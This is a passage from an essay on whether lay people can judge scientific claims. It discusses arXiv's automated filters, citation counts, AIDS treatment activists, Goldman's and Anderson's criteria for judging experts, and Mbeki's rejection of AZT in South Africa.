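Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, explains how the two main filters work. The subject filter ignores the few hundred most common words and uses technical ones such as "superconductivity" or "black hole". It is a naive Bayesian classifier, so it treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and calculates which arXiv category would most probably produce that mixture. If the paper fits no category, the software flags it. Ginsparg built the filter only to sort papers by subject, and was surprised that the ones it could not place were often fringe work.

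The style filter measures how often an author uses each of the common words that the subject filter throws away. These frequencies vary with the subject and with the author's native language. Ginsparg compresses them into a two-dimensional map, where physics papers gather in one region and computer science papers in another, with a few outliers. He explains this by arguing that people who train in a field learn a characteristic way of writing that outsiders do not reproduce.

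Ginsparg checked the filters against the moderators' decisions for July 2014 to July 2015. Of 55,667 physics submissions, arXiv rejected 537, or just under 1 per cent. Some of these were too short for the software or not in English, and the filters had flagged 88 per cent of the rest. Moderators also moved 302 papers into "general physics", a category that many physicists regard as a dumping ground, and the filters had flagged 91 per cent of those they could process.

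These figures probably overstate how well the filters work. Moderators rarely look closely at a paper that the software has not flagged, so a bad paper that the filters missed would seldom appear among the rejections. Moderators also see the subject filter's results when they decide. Collins and colleagues do not report how many acceptable papers the filters flagged, so it is hard to tell how well the filters distinguish acceptable papers from bad ones.

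The filters can catch some of what insiders dismiss. Collins had earlier asked LIGO physicists about a paper claiming that their instrument could not detect gravitational waves. They gave him many reasons for ignoring it, and the software would have flagged it too. A lay reader might also learn to spot warning signs in such papers, such as constant self-citation. So Collins and Reyes-Galindo each chose two papers that they expected to look respectable.

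Collins began with a 1996 paper by Weber and a colleague, Radak. They reported that pulses in Weber's detector coincided with gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of high-energy radiation from space. If correct, the result would have deserved a Nobel prize. Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about the paper in the late 1990s and could not find one who had read it.

His other choice, a paper by Aglietta and colleagues, concerned a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987. Two bar detectors, in Rome and Maryland, had apparently registered signals at about the same time as a burst of neutrinos from the explosion. But the Maryland detector was Weber's, and the Italian group had supported him and published other results that physicists did not believe. *Physical Review* rejected the paper, later published a critique of it, and then refused to print a reply to the critique. By the accepted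 theory of the bars' sensitivity, the star would have had to convert 2,400 times the mass of the sun entirely into gravitational waves to produce the signal, a difficulty the paper acknowledges.

These are good examples of papers that a field had stopped believing. But both appeared in *Il Nuovo Cimento*, a journal that gravitational-wave physicists do not rate highly. A reader who checked the journal's standing, as Nattrass did in the AZT case, would have had some reason for caution. Collins and colleagues admit this, but they don't think the journal's reputation is low enough to justify telling people to ignore everything it publishes.

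Reyes-Galindo picked a 2015 paper by Mostepanenko on the Casimir effect, a tiny force between surfaces that are very close together. In the early 2000s physicists had disagreed about which of two models of a metal surface to use when comparing theory with precise measurements. Neither side won, and younger researchers moved on to other questions. Mostepanenko went back over the old arguments. A specialist the researchers consulted said that insiders would react with "oh no, not this again!", but that papers of this kind were technically correct. Since the dispute was still unsettled and some physicists still thought highly of the work, the paper is better evidence that a subject can go out of fashion than that outsiders will trust discredited science.

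The last paper, by Beyer in 1978, is about the pressure that sound waves exert. Reyes-Galindo and his co-authors had cited it in a paper of their own. It came from a highly ranked journal, and other researchers had cited it often. The senior co-author, who had published in acoustics, approved the choice. A referee then told them that Beyer's paper belonged to a "silly polemic" of the 1970s and that citing it might start the silliness again. They replaced the reference, and the journal accepted their paper within three days.

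Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the case against Beyer rests on that one referee. If the referee was right, somebody who had published in acoustics had missed the problem too. Very few people would then have domain-specific discrimination, and a minister who wanted to rely on it would have to be careful which acoustics expert she asked.

The filters flagged none of the four papers as fringe. Aglietta and colleagues' paper would have received a second look, but only to decide whether to class it under instruments or high-energy physics. Weber's passed even though it was nearly twenty years old and the researchers had worried that its style would look dated.

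### Citation counts

A reader might hope to avoid the problem by checking how often other scientists have cited a paper. Collins and colleagues looked up the citation counts on 6 August 2015.

| Paper | Google Scholar | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Radak, 1996 | 8 | 7 |
| Aglietta and others, 1989 | 67 | 42 |
| Beyer, 1978 | 93 | 74 |
| Wakefield and others, 1998 | 2,142 | 953 |

Mostepanenko's paper was too new for its citation count to be useful. It had five citations from preprints, including two by Mostepanenko and one that was highly critical.

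The most cited paper in the table, by Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues, started the British vaccine scare. *The Lancet* published it and later retracted it, and researchers were still citing it in 2015. A citation count alone does not show how many of the citations are critical. At least one citation of Aglietta and colleagues came from physicists who wanted to discredit the result because they feared it would harm LIGO's funding.

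Low citation counts are also ambiguous, because much published science is never cited. Even in high-energy physics, where uncited papers are relatively rare, between 6 and 11 per cent of the published papers on arXiv had no citations except self-citations.

But a low citation count is stronger evidence that specialists doubt a paper when its claim is enormous. Of the eight citations to Weber's paper, three were by Collins, one by a journalist and one by Weber's wife, the astronomer Virginia Trimble, which leaves three ordinary citations in nearly twenty years. A later paper defending the 1987 signals, posted on arXiv in 2008, was cited once, in a footnote to a doctoral thesis. If physicists had believed either result, they would have rushed to follow it up. Collins and colleagues accept that an absence of citations can support other evidence. A reader who knew no physicists could therefore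 have become suspicious of Weber's paper by comparing the attention it received with the attention it would have attracted if specialists had believed it. The same check would not have worked for Beyer's paper.

Wakefield's paper poses a different problem for the view that reading misleads. It described twelve children and stated that it had not proved an association between the vaccine and their condition. Wakefield raised the alarm at a press conference and in a video, where he went beyond what he and his co-authors had published. Collins and colleagues themselves say that even casual scrutiny would have shown how little support there was. A parent who read the paper carefully would have been better informed than one who relied on the news.

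### How far the test supports the argument

Collins and colleagues argue that if filters this sophisticated cannot pick out a discredited paper, an ordinary citizen is unlikely to manage it. This inference is weak because the filters only check whether an author writes like a member of the field, and Weber wrote like one because he had been one for decades.

Simple outward signs have the same limitation. Kelk and Devine (2012) compared 20 physics papers from arXiv with 20 from viXra, a rival site for people who cannot get their work onto arXiv. All the arXiv papers had authors with a university or similar affiliation, against 35 per cent of the viXra papers, and the arXiv papers had more than twice as many references on average. Such signs help a reader separate professionals from amateurs, but they don't help when the discredited author is a professional.

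Nobody designed the filters to find discredited claims, either. They are updated partly from the decisions of moderators, who are deliberately lenient. Moderators told Reyes-Galindo that they would accept a paper from a familiar author even if they expected to disagree with its conclusions. A moderator who knew all about Weber might therefore have let his paper through, in which case the software made the same decision an insider would have. However, Ginsparg said that the system flags papers on certain topics that physicists have long abandoned, so it may catch those topics more easily than it catches authors whom physicists no longer take seriously.

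Unlike a word counter, a person who worked through Aglietta and colleagues' paper could notice that its figure of 2,400 solar masses is far more than any known star contains. She would not learn from this that physicists distrusted the Italian group, but she would have a good reason to find out what other physicists thought before relying on the result.

Collins and Reyes-Galindo chose all four papers because they already knew of doubts about them, and they explain that no automatic search could have produced such a list. That follows from their theory, but a list chosen this way doesn't show how common such papers are. Somebody who meets one in every hundred papers she reads is in much less danger than somebody who meets one in five. The test also included no trusted papers for comparison and no human readers. A better test would pair each discredited paper with a trusted one on the same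 subject, and ask lay people with ordinary internet access which one specialists believed. Collins and colleagues also allow that software that used more than word patterns would probably do better.

Even if lay readers of physics did badly on such a test, the result might not apply to medicine. Weber's critics left much of their case unwritten, but medical researchers regularly publish systematic reviews, which gather the trials on a question and assess their quality. A reader can therefore rely on the reviewers' judgement without meeting them. Weinel himself says that such a review can show whether a dispute is still going on.

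Weinel searched for peer-reviewed papers that clearly stated that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits. He found only one, the review that Mbeki had praised, and it came out in November 1999, after the speech to parliament. None of the scientific papers that Brink cited against giving the drug to pregnant women reached that conclusion. Weinel, a sociologist, also interviewed South African scientists, but he learned this from the literature. The specialists' verdict on AZT was already in the journals when Mbeki told parliament to go and read, whereas the physicists' verdict on Weber's bars was hard to find in print before 1992.

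## The view that lay people can read the literature to good effect

If the journals already contained the specialists' verdict on AZT, somebody with no scientific training could in principle have found it there. American AIDS activists started reading the research on AIDS drugs in the 1980s, and by the early 1990s some of them were voting on the committees that oversaw the drug trials. The sociologist Steven Epstein's study of how they got there is the best case for the view that lay people can read the literature to good effect.

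### The American treatment activists

Epstein (1995) shows in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* that most of the leading AIDS activists began as novices in science. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, a group known for its street protests. His only scientific background was his father's subscription to *Scientific American*. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for ACT UP's members.

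Brenda Lein understood nothing at her first meeting of a treatment committee in San Francisco. Another member gave her a stack of reading on a single protein, about a foot high, and when she read it at home she didn't understand that either. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing, with a jargon that anybody could learn by sitting through it.

The activists tended to learn in the opposite order from medical students. They began with the protocol of a particular trial, which sets out who may take part and what they will take. They then read about how the drug worked, and after that about how HIV multiplies and damages the immune system and how companies and government committees test and approve drugs. They also went to scientific conferences and got help from sympathetic professionals, some of whom belonged to the movement.

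The activists objected mainly to the rules on who could enter a trial. Researchers wanted patients who resembled one another and took no other medicines, because differences between patients can hide a drug's effect or imitate one. Terry Sutton, who had an eye infection that threatened to blind him, could not join a trial of a promising drug because he had already taken a different one. His roommate was putting off treatment altogether to stay eligible for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials, or secretly took other medicines once they were in. The activists argued that the rules encouraged this deception, which made the data messier than they looked.

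The activists had support in the medical literature. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, distinguished "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. A fastidious trial uses uniform groups to get an unambiguous answer, while a pragmatic trial includes the range of patients and treatments that doctors see in practice. An ethicist repeated the distinction in a book in 1986, and two years later it appeared in *AIDS Treatment News*, a newsletter edited by John James, a former computer programmer. Some biostatisticians also agreed with the activists that a trial must include the kinds of people who will eventually use the drug if its results are to apply to them.

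The activists won broader entry criteria for trials, more varied participants and permission for patients to take other medicines while enrolled. They gained seats on hospital review boards and on the committees of the National Institutes of Health, which funds the public trials. Their campaigning also led to a definition of AIDS that included conditions affecting women. Several published their arguments in scientific journals.

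James's use of Feinstein is probably the clearest example of reading to good effect. James, a programmer, took a methodological argument from a medical journal and applied it to a problem he understood better than many researchers did.

Some of the activists impressed the scientists who dealt with them. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's institute for infectious diseases, said that some had no idea what they were talking about but others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he went on to call Harrington "a very sophisticated important contributor".

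These remarks are good evidence that some activists learned the science. The changes to the trials are weaker evidence, because the activists had other ways to persuade people. Researchers needed patients who would enrol and follow the rules, and activists could bring more than a thousand demonstrators to the National Institutes of Health.

The argument was also partly about which risks were worth taking, and a patient can have a say in that without reading any papers. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997) describes how Martin Delaney, later an AIDS activist, took an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis. It cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because of such side effects, but Delaney thought the cure was worth the nerve damage.

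It is also unclear whether the activists were right about trial design. As hopes of a quick cure faded, some of their leaders moved back towards fastidious trials because they wanted hard data, and other activists accused them of falling for the aura of science. Epstein does not try to settle which side was right. He studies how people come to be believed, and scientists can believe someone who is wrong.

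### The Treatment Action Campaign

Fifteen people founded the Treatment Action Campaign, a group of lay campaigners, in South Africa in 1998. Trials supported giving AZT to pregnant women, and the group was already calling for this when President Mbeki spoke against the drug in October 1999.

Nathan Geffen, who joined the campaign's work in 2000, is a good example of how its members could handle the evidence. In *Debunking Delusions*, Geffen (2010) goes back to the trial that led to AZT's approval, in which 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo died within six months, against one of the 145 on AZT. A 2006 article in *Harper's* magazine implied that the researchers had abandoned the trial because patients in the placebo group were getting hold of AZT. Geffen compares this with the American regulator's explanation that the early results strongly suggested AZT was keeping people alive.

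He also points out the trial's faults. Only 27 patients took AZT for more than four months, so the trial ended before anyone could see how quickly the virus became resistant. He therefore looks at the other trials and counts 15 that compared AZT with a placebo in people with HIV. AZT did not do worse than the placebo in any of them, and it did much better in several.

Geffen also describes SMART, a trial of more than 5,000 patients that tested whether people could safely take breaks from combinations of antiretrovirals. He and his colleagues hoped they could, since breaks would make treatment cheaper and easier. But the patients who took breaks were more than twice as likely to fall ill or die. Geffen accepted this result, and noticed that it also rebutted the claim that the drugs were poison. If the drugs did more harm than good, the patients who took less of them should have done better.

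This is careful reading, but Geffen was writing after a decade of work on the subject, and he thanks more than twenty HIV researchers and clinicians by name for inspiring and teaching him. He also doesn't recommend that patients judge medicines for themselves. He argues that hardly anyone has time to learn enough, that even doctors cannot know every field, and that regulators should therefore judge medicines by the best scientific evidence. His main charge is that Mbeki interfered with this system.

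The campaign became well known for "treatment literacy", teaching people with HIV how the disease affects them and which medicines work. Most of this teaching came too late to explain the campaign's stand on AZT in 1999. *Speaking in tongues* (2001), by the South African media organisation Health-e, called treatment literacy "relatively undeveloped" in the country. Johanna Ncala, who worked on the programmes, says they began in 2003. The campaign's position in 1999 must have depended on a much smaller group than the people it later taught.

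Those who did learn had help. According to Robins, in *‘Long Live Zackie, Long Live’*, the activists worked with scientists and health professionals to answer the dissidents. Ncala explains in *How to do treatment literacy* that the campaign called its teachers "treatment literacy practitioners", which made it easier for medical staff to accept them. Once the staff saw these teachers helping people to get on treatment, they asked for more teachers.

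*Ambiguities of 'Culture' and the Antiretroviral Rollout in South Africa* (Ashforth and Nattrass 2006) describes the programme as educating people into a conventional scientific understanding. A patient might learn that HIV makes frequent copying errors, that some of these errors let it survive a drug, and that it is much less likely to survive three drugs at once. She would then know why she had to take all three every day at about the same time, and that knowledge could save her life. But her teachers had already chosen which science to teach her, so her success is weak evidence that she could have chosen correctly between the specialists and the dissidents on her own.

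### Reading to understand and reading to overrule

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that reading the literature is much better suited to understanding what specialists believe than to deciding whether they are right. In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) argues that on a subject with real experts, a lay person who wants the truth should usually accept what they say. He doesn't accuse those who reject expert opinion of laziness. Some online groups that opposed masks during the Covid-19 pandemic held tutorials on gathering and analysing the official figures. Levy thinks the difficulty is that weighing such evidence takes very specialised training, which even researchers in a neighbouring field may lack, while plausible but misleading material is easy to find.

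For Levy, understanding means being able to explain why something happened and what would have happened otherwise. People can gain it even when they are wrong about the main question. For example, somebody who believes that American officials were complicit in the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have learned more than most people about how fire weakens a steel building.

Levy therefore recommends what he calls exploratory inquiry. When pupils test Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, their results often don't fit the law, and they rightly blame their measurements. A lay person who reads medical papers should likewise expect to find arguments against the specialists that she can't answer, and should suspect her own reading before she suspects the specialists. If problems keep accumulating from different directions, she has some reason to worry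 and should consult people who know more.

This advice would protect a reader from most bad arguments, but it would make her slow to notice when specialists are wrong. It also requires her to know who the specialists are. Levy admits that the reader has to rely on scientific institutions to identify themselves, and on the rest of society to accept their claim. That was harder than usual in South Africa in 2000, because the president and the health minister were disputing what the country's medical scientists told them. A citizen who followed Levy's rule would first have had to work out that the president's panel did not represent scientific opinion.

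Levy accepts that lay people occasionally correct experts, especially when the experts have left out the people concerned. He mentions Epstein's activists, who had to learn the language of virology before researchers would listen. The activists fit his account quite well, because specialists already disagreed about trial design, so there was no consensus to overrule, and some of what the activists contributed came from experience. They knew that patients were lying to get into trials, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew about their sheep.

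Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) argue in *Do Your Own Research* that whether lay people can research a question competently depends on two conditions. The person's way of gathering and weighing evidence must lead to the right answer often enough, and she must not be ignoring a reason to distrust it. They imagine somebody who checks for rain by looking for drops on a window. If a neighbour's sprinkler often wets the glass, the method is unreliable, and if she knows about the sprinkler, she is also being careless. Searching for reports that AZT is toxic has a similar flaw. The reports would turn up whether or not the drug did more good than harm, so a reader learns very little from finding many of them.

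More reading may not help. Ballantyne and colleagues describe amateurs who have spent decades trying to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. A mathematician proved in the nineteenth century that this is impossible, but the amateurs try to persuade professionals that the proof is wrong. Beginners can also become overconfident after very little practice.

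Reading the literature also does not always help in an argument. Blanchard (2023), in *Playing the Expert*, imagines two lay people debating whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Each has memorised the points of the experts he favours, and they recite these to each other. Reading has given both of them more to say but has not made either better at choosing an expert.

Ballantyne and colleagues suggest that people ask themselves whether they are competent to answer a question before they try. This is sensible, but, as they recognise, people need some competence to judge their own competence correctly. They put more weight on what they call scaffolding, the support that turns beginners into researchers, such as courses, feedback, tools and colleagues. Some of it is tacit knowledge, on which they cite Collins. ACT UP gave its members a good deal of scaffolding, including a glossary, regular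 meetings and people who could explain the difficult parts.

### Reading or talking?

Collins and Evans can accept everything Epstein reports and still deny that reading was enough. On their theory, activists who spent years talking with researchers at conferences and on committees succeeded because they had gained interactional expertise as well as primary source knowledge.

Harrington's progress fits this explanation. He had studied before he gave the talk that appalled Richman, and he became impressive after years in the researchers' company. But he must have kept reading during those years, so we can't tell from his case whether the reading or the company made the difference. Lein's case points the other way, since she learned the vocabulary by rereading papers in her room, though she also had a committee of experienced activists around her. Epstein writes that a basic command of the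 language got activists into medical institutions, which suggests that some of them did much of their learning before they talked with scientists.

This reply risks making it impossible to refute the claim that reading alone misleads. If a lay reader gets a scientific question wrong, Collins and Evans can say that she lacked immersion. If she gets it right, they can look for a doctor or researcher she talked to, and they will nearly always find one, because people who care enough about a disease to read the journals usually end up talking to somebody who works on it. Geffen's list of teachers would count as evidence of such contact. Where contact is missing, they can appeal to familiarity with science in general, as Weinel did for the zoologist and the economist who saw through the review that Mbeki admired.

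The theory can escape this objection, because researchers can measure immersion separately from success. The Cardiff group did so in its tests on colour blindness and perfect pitch, where it could predict who would pass before anyone took the test. For lay readers, Collins and Evans would have to say in advance how much conversation counts and with whom, such as whether the relevant field includes nurses in AIDS clinics or only the people who run trials. A low threshold would make nearly every patient an insider, and probably Mbeki too, since he could talk to some of the world's leading AIDS scientists on his own panel.

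The most useful evidence would come from lay readers who had no contact with the field and who recorded their judgements before anyone knew the outcome. Recording them early matters because readers can look up how an old dispute ended, and because people remember the amateurs who turned out to be right. Harrington is in Epstein's article because he succeeded. A fair count would also include activists who studied just as hard and backed a useless drug.

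Some early records of AIDS activists' judgements probably survive. In the mid-1980s activists set up "buyers' clubs", which imported unproven treatments for patients, and each purchase was in effect a judgement that a drug was worth trying. Newsletters such as *AIDS Treatment News* assessed research as it came out. A historian could compare these judgements with later trial results to see how often the activists were right. This would be a better measure of their judgement than the respect they earned from scientists. It still wouldn't show what people can achieve by reading alone, because the people who ran the newsletters and clubs were often in touch with doctors.

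An experiment could separate the effect of contact with specialists from the effect of help in understanding the papers. Researchers might recruit people who knew nobody in a field and give them the same papers on a question that a large trial was about to settle. Some would read alone. Others would read for the same number of hours and also spend several months talking with specialists. A third group would have a glossary and weekly meetings with a good science teacher, but no contact with anybody from the field. All the participants would then write down which papers they thought the specialists took seriously and what they themselves expected the trial to find.

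Collins and Evans would expect the people who had talked with specialists to be clearly better than the rest at picking out the papers that specialists took seriously. If more ordinary scaffolding is enough, the study group should do almost as well. If the solitary readers did equally well, Collins and Evans could not explain this by immersion, because the experimenters would have made sure that these readers had none.

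## The view that outsiders should judge the experts and not the papers

A minister who has to decide about a drug may have no time to read the literature or get to know the people who wrote it, but she can still find out about the people who are arguing. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own in their field that she would rely on. He compares her to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

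### Evidence about the experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use.

| Evidence | What the novice has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Watch how each expert answers the other | A practised debater can seem better informed than she is |
| Agreement from other experts | Find out how many support each side | Many of them may be repeating one source |
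| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Check degrees, posts and reputations | A profession can award credentials without having much real expertise |
| Interests and biases | Find out what each expert stands to gain | Both may have something to gain, or the whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | Check how earlier claims turned out | The results may be hard to find |

Goldman uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to show why counting experts can mislead. Call the disputed claim H, and let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of it. The weight of both endorsements together is

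P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

Suppose the first expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. She is then four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false, so a novice who began at even odds should now think the claim 80 per cent likely. If a second expert is equally good and works independently, his endorsement multiplies the odds by four again, and the probability rises to about 94 per cent. But if he believes whatever the first expert believes, he would have endorsed the claim after she did whether or not it was true. His endorsement then multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 80 per cent however many such followers there are.

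The novice therefore needs to know how the experts came to agree. Their agreement counts for more if they ran separate experiments, or if there is evidence that one expert looked hard for mistakes in another's reasoning.

Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

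He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert could make in advance. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will know. Likewise, anyone can check whether a mechanic's advice on how to mend a car worked.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about what lay people can do. Anderson, also a philosopher, assumes a citizen with a high-school education who looks no further than the first few results of a simple web search and the prominent links in them. The citizen has to assess three things about each speaker:

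- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people in eight levels, from lay people to the leaders of a field. Their word should count for much more once they are publishing research in the field itself.
- **Honesty.** The citizen looks for conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading statistics and quotations out of context.
- **Responsibility to other researchers.** She checks whether the speaker submits work to peer review, shares data and answers criticism.

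Anderson gives an example of the last of these. Somebody who rejects evolution says there are no fossils linking one species to another, and a palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading to modern whales. If the denier repeats himself, a lay person can see that he hasn't answered. But if he replies, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles, he has given an answer, and the lay person cannot fault him on this test.

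The citizen then looks for a consensus in literature reviews, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. If she finds one, Anderson advises her to accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent. Otherwise she should suspend judgement.

Anderson tried this on climate change. She found a survey of research papers through Wikipedia. In the survey, 75 per cent of the papers accepted or assumed that people were warming the planet, 25 per cent took no position and none disagreed. Many Americans nevertheless doubted it. Anderson thinks citizens can judge experts well but often fail to because of irresponsible media, social circles that divide along party lines, and distrust of experts whose findings clash with their values.

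### Social judgement in place of technical judgement

Collins and Weinel are warier of everyday social sense. In *Transmuted Expertise* they rank it among the least reliable of the social skills people use to judge technical claims, but describe a few cases where it works very well.

One example is the belief that astronauts landed on the Moon. Scientists explaining why they believe it tend to mention technical details, such as the loss of radio contact when the spacecraft passed behind the Moon. NASA could have faked these. It is much harder to believe that everyone in such a large conspiracy kept quiet, or that the Soviet Union would have missed the chance to expose it.

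Another example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could happen in a simple apparatus at room temperature. By the end of the 1990s, people who knew about it only from the news could tell that scientists had tried it and given up. Martin Fleischmann, who helped found the field, was a Fellow of the Royal Society and still believed in it. Anyone who went by his qualifications or earlier successes would have been misled. Collins and Weinel add that a scientist from another planet, with only the published papers to go on, would have struggled to work out who was right.

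However, the newspaper reader got cold fusion right because the newspapers did. The same reader could easily have misjudged the MMR vaccine, when journalists gave a false impression of balance. Collins and Weinel accept this, and say that the public would probably have judged correctly if journalists had handled the story properly.

They therefore add a more specialised skill, which they call sociological discrimination. Somebody who has it understands how scientists organise their work and knows, for example, that there are enough journals for a dispute to continue in print for generations after most of the field has lost interest. Collins and Weinel expect sociologists of science to have this skill, a conclusion that favours their own profession. But the checks they describe for AZT are largely the ones that Cherry, a zoologist, and Nattrass, an economist, had made.

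### Weinel's test for an inauthentic controversy

Weinel thinks Goldman expects too much of the novice. Weinel asks her to decide only whether specialists are really arguing, and he doesn't claim to tell her whom to believe if they are.

Weinel calls a scientific controversy inauthentic when the public disagreement does not reflect real uncertainty among the relevant experts. Other scholars call such disputes "manufactured". Ceccarelli explains in *Controversy over Uncertainty* that they mean somebody has invented the controversy for a public audience, often to delay regulation. Weinel's definition does not require deliberate invention, so it also covers a president who has sincerely misjudged the literature.

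Weinel uses an imagined case to draw up four criteria for telling whether a controversy is genuine. In it, he wakes up convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer and issues a press release. Newspapers find kiwi eaters with lung cancer, and campaigners demand a ban. Scientists deny the link, but the row continues.

The claim's proponents must try to fit it with existing science, changing only as much of that science as they need to. A book chapter that South Africa's health minister sent to her provincial departments in 2000 failed this criterion. It claimed that the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA had developed HIV to reduce the world's population.

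The person who starts the controversy must also have relevant expertise, though it need not be academic. Someone who knew the kiwi industry and had seen many of its workers die of lung cancer would be more credible than Weinel with his press release.

The claim must rest on some systematic work, such as an experiment or a careful set of observations, and specialists must still be arguing about that work. If they have rejected it, or have never taken it seriously enough to reply, Weinel thinks politicians should treat the matter as closed until something new reopens it.

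He admits that there will be borderline cases, and that no set of rules can tell people exactly how to apply it.

### What Mbeki could have found out in 1999

The claim that AZT was too toxic for pregnant women passes the first part of Weinel's test. It was an ordinary medical claim about a drug with real side effects, so Mbeki could not have dismissed it as he might a story about aliens. To judge it, he would have had to find out who was making it.

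Mbeki could have started with how many specialists agreed. According to Weinel, he would have learned by asking them that the vast majority thought the benefits of antiretrovirals in preventing transmission to babies far outweighed the risks. Collins and Weinel also report hundreds of papers that described AZT's risks and still concluded that the benefits were greater. The one paper on the other side, Papadopulos-Eleopulos's review, had not yet come out when Mbeki spoke, so the count was then hundreds to none. Researchers who reviewed AZT's safety in 2000 ignored her paper.

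This agreement is more impressive in light of Goldman's point about independence, because it rested on separate trials in the United States, Thailand and Côte d'Ivoire. By contrast, the 5,000 signatures on the Durban Declaration are weaker evidence that HIV causes AIDS than 5,000 independent judgments would be, because many of the signatories must have relied on the same research.

Mbeki could then have asked whether the critics had worked on the drugs. Brink was a lawyer. The Vissers were promoting their own treatment, which gave them a reason to disparage AZT. The critical review was written mainly by people who had done no substantial research on HIV and who supported the claim that nobody had ever proved the virus existed. Anderson counts a crackpot theory on one subject as a reason to distrust a speaker on another, and her example is the denial that HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki could have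 used this rule in 1999, when he was still publicly treating AIDS as a disease that people caught from one another.

Duesberg is harder to place on Anderson's ranking. He was a leading molecular biologist, so he would rank high if the judge took the field to be molecular biology. If she took it to be the treatment of HIV, he would be an outsider with some related knowledge.

Finally, Mbeki could have checked how the dissidents' earlier claims had fared. Weinel thinks specialists would have told him that researchers had refuted those claims many times. Dissidents would have disputed that, but another check required much less trust in specialists. Duesberg blamed AIDS in the West partly on AZT, yet American AIDS deaths had fallen sharply as more patients took antiretrovirals in combination, often with AZT among them. If the drugs had been an important cause of the disease, deaths should have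 risen. As with the eclipse, an ordinary person could see how the prediction had turned out. This didn't show that AZT was safe in pregnancy, but it was a good reason to doubt Duesberg's judgement about the drug.

Anderson's test of whether people answer their critics would have helped less. Papadopulos-Eleopulos did answer Cherry about the article that contradicted her, so a lay person using this test could not fault her. But she answered that the article's authors had been obliged to say what they did, and the same reply could be used to dismiss almost any inconvenient conclusion.

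A web search like Anderson's would also have been risky for Mbeki, who did search the web and found virusmyth.net. Wikipedia did not exist yet. But a president can telephone almost any scientist in his country, so his failure to check is harder to excuse than an ordinary reader's.

All this assumes that the judge already trusts somebody. South Africa's health minister rejected a favourable report on AZT from the country's own drug regulator. A government that distrusts its regulator, the drug's manufacturer and the medical journals will learn little from their opinions of one another. It could still judge experts by their track records, because outsiders can sometimes see for themselves whether a claim came true.

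Hospitals kept withholding the drug while the government decided, so suspending judgement, as Anderson advises when there is no consensus, would not have been neutral either.

### Objections to the ladder

A reviewer in *American Scientist* (2008) complains that *Rethinking Expertise* does not tell a juror or an official which fields are relevant to a question, or which experts to trust. The reviewer thinks the book's scheme makes sense when a single specialty is clearly the right one, but not when several compete.

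The review's example is Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that thousands of people blamed for birth defects. Judges had to decide how far to admit evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and combined analyses of earlier studies. Someone could be at the top of the ladder in one of these and near the bottom in the others. Goldman describes the American legal test from 1923 to 1993, which required the method behind an expert's testimony to be generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court's ruling in a Bendectin case made general acceptance only one of four considerations. Neither version covers cases where two fields each accept their own methods and reach opposite conclusions.

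Researchers have applied Collins and Evans's ideas to problems that cross several fields. According to an abstract on Cardiff University's list of publications, Lekelia Jenkins compared four people who had tried to stop dolphins dying in tuna nets. She concluded that solving the problem might need several kinds of contributory expertise, which one person rarely has, and that interactional expertise helped to combine them. She also found that disputes over who had the authority to decide had hindered the work, which somewhat supports the reviewer.

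The objection has less force against the case for AZT. Trial researchers, HIV clinicians and the drug regulator all supported using it in pregnancy, so it hardly mattered which of them Mbeki asked. The choice would have mattered more on a question such as whether mothers with HIV should use infant formula, because that depends on clean water and money as well as on the virus.

Other critics object to how Collins and Evans frame the problem. *Experts* (Crease, 2007) reports that some sociologists consider Collins and Evans's position undemocratic and elitist. Crease himself points out that technical disagreements generally don't drive these controversies, though he says Collins and Evans know this. Brian Wynne, who studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, object that Collins and Evans treat public questions as technical ones, which also narrows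 who may answer them. In South Africa, for instance, a debate about AZT's toxicity could leave out whether the country should pay for the drug and whether poor women could feed their babies safely afterwards.

Collins and Evans can reply that their scheme leaves such choices to the political phase. In a study of British debates about medical genomics, Evans and Alexandra Plows similarly argue that citizens without any expertise should help scrutinise science and hold it to account. This is a good answer to the charge of elitism but a weaker one to Wynne and Jasanoff, because somebody still has to separate the technical questions from the political ones before either phase can begin. That was fairly easy with AZT. Mbeki could have refused the drug because of its cost and defended that choice politically, but he said that medical researchers considered it dangerous.

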